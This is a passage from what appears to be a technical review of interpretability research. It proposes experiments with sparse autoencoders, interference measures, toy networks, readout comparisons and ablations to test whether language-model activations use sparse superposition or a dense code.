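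We would run this experiment on many pairs of features, some with overlapping directions and some with orthogonal ones. If the code is sparsely packed, leakage should grow with overlap and disappear for orthogonal pairs. If the code is structured, leakage should be largest between related features and should usually help. If the directions are artifacts of the dictionary, their overlaps should not predict leakage in the network.

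Small overlaps are hard to measure. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap between random directions is 0.016, while cross-talk from other active features has a standard deviation of 0.11. If those other features vary freely, we need about 2,500 texts of each kind to measure the leakage to within 0.003. Matched texts reduce the number needed because much of the background cancels. We should also estimate the readout vector from separate texts, because a probe trained on texts where B varies will tilt away from B and hide the leakage.

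The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of texts. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that a model may separate features more widely if it often has to read them together. Overlapping pairs would then tend to occur together less often, so the two groups would differ in co-occurrence as well as angle. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) controls for a related problem by matching each pair of latents that has high interference but little similarity in meaning with a pair from the same layer that is equally similar but has low interference. The test needs to match pairs on co-occurrence in the same way.

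### Interference between fitted latents

The closest measurement comes from Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They argue that an overlap between two latents has no effect unless both are active, so a measure of interference should include how often that happens and how strongly. For latents $i$ and $j$ with unit directions, they define effective interference as

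$$I_{ij} = (D_i \cdot D_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs. With a cosine of 0.3, two latents that are active together on 1% of tokens with an average product of 4 have an effective interference of 0.012. Two latents with the same cosine that are active together on 0.1% of tokens with an average product of 40 have the same effective interference. Keeping the three factors separate distinguishes frequent weak interference from rare strong interference.

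Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders of four designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and 40 active at a time. During training, the overall overlap between the latents' directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. The directions of latents that were often active together moved towards right angles, and overlap built up among the others. We would expect the same pattern in a network's features if they were sparsely packed.

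However, the design of the SAE can produce the same pattern. In the most restricted version, the encoder uses the decoder's own directions and has no offsets. Suppose two latents should have the values $z_1$ and $z_2$. The encoder reads the first as

$$D_1 \cdot (z_1D_1 + z_2D_2) = z_1 + \rho_{12}z_2$$

which is correct only if $\rho_{12} = 0$. Training therefore pushes latents that are active together towards right angles, whatever the network does. When Costa and Tolooshams gave the encoder offsets, adjustable lengths or its own directions, many of these pairs kept a positive overlap. With its own directions, the encoder could read each latent while largely ignoring the others.

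In those less restricted SAEs, positive and negative interference together amounted to 40% to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. They partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of 15% to 25%. A positive term only means that two components add to the length of the reconstruction, not that one helps the network read the other. Costa and Tolooshams say that their measure doesn't describe interactions between the network's true features, and that splitting or absorption can change it. They also measured latents in ordinary text rather than presenting features together and alone.

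The earlier experiment showed pictures of an elephant and a pink ball together and alone to test whether activations add up, but it didn't compare overlapping pairs with orthogonal ones. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead uses a penalty to make features almost orthogonal, then measures the side effects of interventions. On data about animals, the strongest penalty raised a score for the generated text from 0.76 to 0.82 but barely changed an internal measure of interference. On data about locations, the internal measure fell from 0.24 to 0.18, but the text score didn't improve. If overlap were the main cause of side effects, we would expect both measures to improve on both datasets.

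### Networks with known features

With artificial data we can change the causes of superposition one at a time. The experiment trains many networks on known features and varies three things: the width $m$, the probability $p$ that a feature is active, and the correlation $c$ between features. The last two are easy to confuse. Two features that are each active with probability $p$ are active together with probability

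$$p^2 + c\,p(1-p)$$

When two features are each active with probability $p = 0.05$, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability that both are active from 0.25% to 2.6%, without making either feature more common. If the correlation also changes in an experiment that varies $p$, we can't tell which of the two changes rearranged the features.

If features share neurons because of sparse packing, sharing should increase as $p$ or $m$ falls with the correlation fixed. If the code is structured, changing the correlation should rearrange the directions even with $p$ and $m$ fixed. If sharing is an accident of training, some features should share neurons even when $m$ is larger than the number of features, and which features share should vary between seeds.

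All three effects have appeared in the toy networks described earlier, and Stevinson and colleagues varied width and the number of classes separately in their work on attacks. An experiment that varies all three factors in every combination is still missing, and it would matter because the factors interact. With cyclic correlations, for example, the same features formed a circle at small widths and opposite pairs at larger ones.

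Each network also needs a fair baseline, such as the one in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), which compares a one-layer autoencoder with a version whose feature directions are all perpendicular. The difference in loss measures how much the network gains from overlap. The paper replaces the ReLU with a power function, so its results may not apply directly to ordinary networks.

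We can test the dictionary separately by generating activations from fixed directions, without training a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used such data and reproduced several failures seen in language models, including poor results when probing for concepts with SAE latents. Because the data consist of sparse linear features by construction, poor probing results from an SAE are weak evidence against sparse features in a language model.

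Board games lie between artificial data and language, because the network is trained normally but the experimenter knows the state of the board. For the earlier chess experiment, Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries from an untrained network scored 0.11 for detecting board properties and 0.01 for rebuilding the board, far below those from the trained model. Even in board games, a score can be misleading because of the input. At layer 1 of the trained model, where probes find little information about the board, the rebuilding score was 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out squares whose pieces hadn't moved from their starting positions.

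### Linear and nonlinear readouts

In a dense code for continuous features, if the feature values and activations are jointly Gaussian, the estimate of a feature with the lowest squared error is a linear function of the activation vector, so no nonlinear readout can do better. In a packed sparse code, a nonlinear readout should have a lower error than a linear one, and its advantage should grow as features become rarer.

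We fit three readouts to the same features with the same training data: a linear map, a linear map with a threshold, and a sparse search using a dictionary. We then compare their errors on new inputs, including combinations of features that never occurred in training. The first readout should stay linear because *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) proves that, for large autoencoders with a single linear decoding layer, training on sparse Gaussian data ends with the same error as training on dense Gaussian data.

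New combinations of features are a particularly demanding test. For example, a probe can be trained to detect feature 1 when three features are represented by the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. Each training input contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, all with the value 1. These inputs give two points in the plane, and the natural probe places its boundary halfway between them. An input with features 1 and 3 lands exactly on that boundary, so the probe can't classify it. A sparse search that allows at most two active features and no negative values recovers both features.

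Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. When given the true dictionary, an iterative sparse search recovered the features almost perfectly on new combinations at every size they tried. SAEs failed, and replacing their encoders with the iterative search didn't make them as accurate, because the directions they had learned were wrong. Classical sparse coding learned better directions in small problems but also failed when there were many features.

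For a million features with 100 active, the formulas give widths of about 920 for sparse recovery and 20,000 for a linear readout. These figures omit constant factors, as the earlier width formulas did, so we can't tell from them which readout would work in a layer of 4,096 dimensions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real activations. On Pythia-70M, sparse search with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat a probe on the raw activations, which fits sparse packing. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, but this is weaker evidence about whether the code is sparse because it compares two sparse methods.

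A nonlinear readout can outperform a linear one for reasons other than packing. A flexible readout can compute a property that the layer doesn't represent, and a curved feature such as a character count may need a nonlinear readout even if it is always active. The comparison should include random labels, an untrained network and features of different rarity. The result would clearly favour packing only if the advantage grew with rarity and a sparse search using fixed directions also achieved it.

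### Removing sparse latents or a dense subspace

The remaining test compares effects on behaviour. Choose a set $S$ of sparse latents, whose contribution to the activation vector is $s = \sum_{i \in S} z_iD_i$. Then choose a subspace of frequently active directions that contains the same variance. If $P$ projects onto that subspace, we want

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(h - \bar h)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - \bar s\rVert^2$$

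We replace each part with its average, or with its value on another input, and measure how much the model's predictions change. As a control, we repeat this with random latents and random subspaces of the same variance.

Under sparse packing, removing the latents should cause large, specific changes on the few inputs where they are active. If the output depends mostly on the dense part, removing the subspace should do more damage than removing the latents, and on most inputs. If the latents are artifacts, removing them should have no more effect than removing random ones.

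Two directions with equal variance can disturb individual inputs by different amounts. A latent that is 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a mean square of 0.1. A dense direction with the same mean square has a typical value of about 0.3 on every token. We should therefore report both the average effect and the effect on tokens where the latent is active.

Sun and colleagues removed a dense subspace and retrained an SAE on what was left, but they compared dictionaries rather than behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a closer experiment, which splits a concept's vector into a sparse combination of 16 directions, holding only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the sparse part for another concept's put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

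The difference is striking, especially since the sparse part is much smaller. But the researchers built those directions from the model's sensitivity to changes in its activations, so we would expect them to affect the output. A fair comparison would need a dense subspace chosen by the same criterion. The experiment also used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

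Two experiments with ordinary dictionaries give a more mixed result. In Pythia-70M, according to Shi and colleagues, about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But removing what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct severely disrupted the model. In GPT-2 small, editing a few latents gave much better control over which of two people the model named when the dictionary's directions were learned than when they were kept random. This is evidence that learned directions contribute something.

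*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* finds that SAE errors alter the model's predictions significantly more than random changes of the same size. The error could be a dense component that the model needs, but it could also contain rare features or systematic mistakes by the encoder. A random change is also a weak control, because much of it may fall along directions that hardly affect the output.

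A latent can also fail this test when its direction is right. In a toy experiment that Shi and colleagues review, 22 latents closely matched the directions of true features. In a well-trained dictionary, two of them were inactive whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 were. Removing such a latent has no effect, though the feature may matter a great deal.

### Mixed outcomes

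A single number for a whole layer would be misleading if the layer had a small dense part and many sparse features. Suppose 100 dense latents share half of the total activation equally, and 10,000 sparse latents share the other half equally. The entropy measure used by Bereska and colleagues would give 2,000 effective features, which describes neither group.

If the dense part fills a few dimensions, we can separate those dimensions from the rest and run the tests on each part. The dense part should resemble its Gaussian surrogate, while the remainder should be much easier to reconstruct sparsely than its own surrogate. The 10% cut-off that Sun and colleagues used for dense latents is a reasonable starting point, but it is arbitrary, so we should try others too.

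This won't work if the dense component is spread over the whole space, as "Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" proposes. We could instead compare the errors that a large dictionary leaves with a Gaussian surrogate fitted to them. If a second dictionary reconstructs the errors no better than the surrogate, the errors probably contain little sparse structure that this method can detect.

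The table lists the predictions for each test. Tests that depend on a fitted dictionary need to be repeated with several dictionary designs and random seeds, because every dictionary here assumes some kind of sparsity.

| Test | Sparse packing | Dense or structured code | Product of the method or of chance | Small dense part plus sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron histograms | nearly Gaussian | can be nearly Gaussian | can be nearly Gaussian | can be nearly Gaussian |
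| Error or bits, compared with a Gaussian surrogate and an untrained network | far lower than for both controls | close to the surrogate, or lowest with blocks of several dimensions | close to one of the controls | close to the surrogate in the dense part, far lower elsewhere |
| Two features together and alone | leakage grows with overlap and mostly does harm | leakage between related features mostly helps | overlaps between latents don't predict leakage | leakage mainly among the sparse features |
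| Known features, with width, rarity and correlation varied separately | sharing increases as features become rarer or width falls | arrangement follows the correlations | some sharing even with room to spare, different for each seed | common features get their own dimensions, rare ones share |
| Linear and nonlinear readouts | nonlinear is better, especially for rare features | linear is as good, except for curved features | similar nonlinear advantage in the controls | linear is enough only for the dense features |
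| Removing latents or a dense subspace of equal variance | latents have large effects on a few inputs | the subspace has larger effects, on most inputs | latents have no more effect than random ones | both have large effects, on different inputs |
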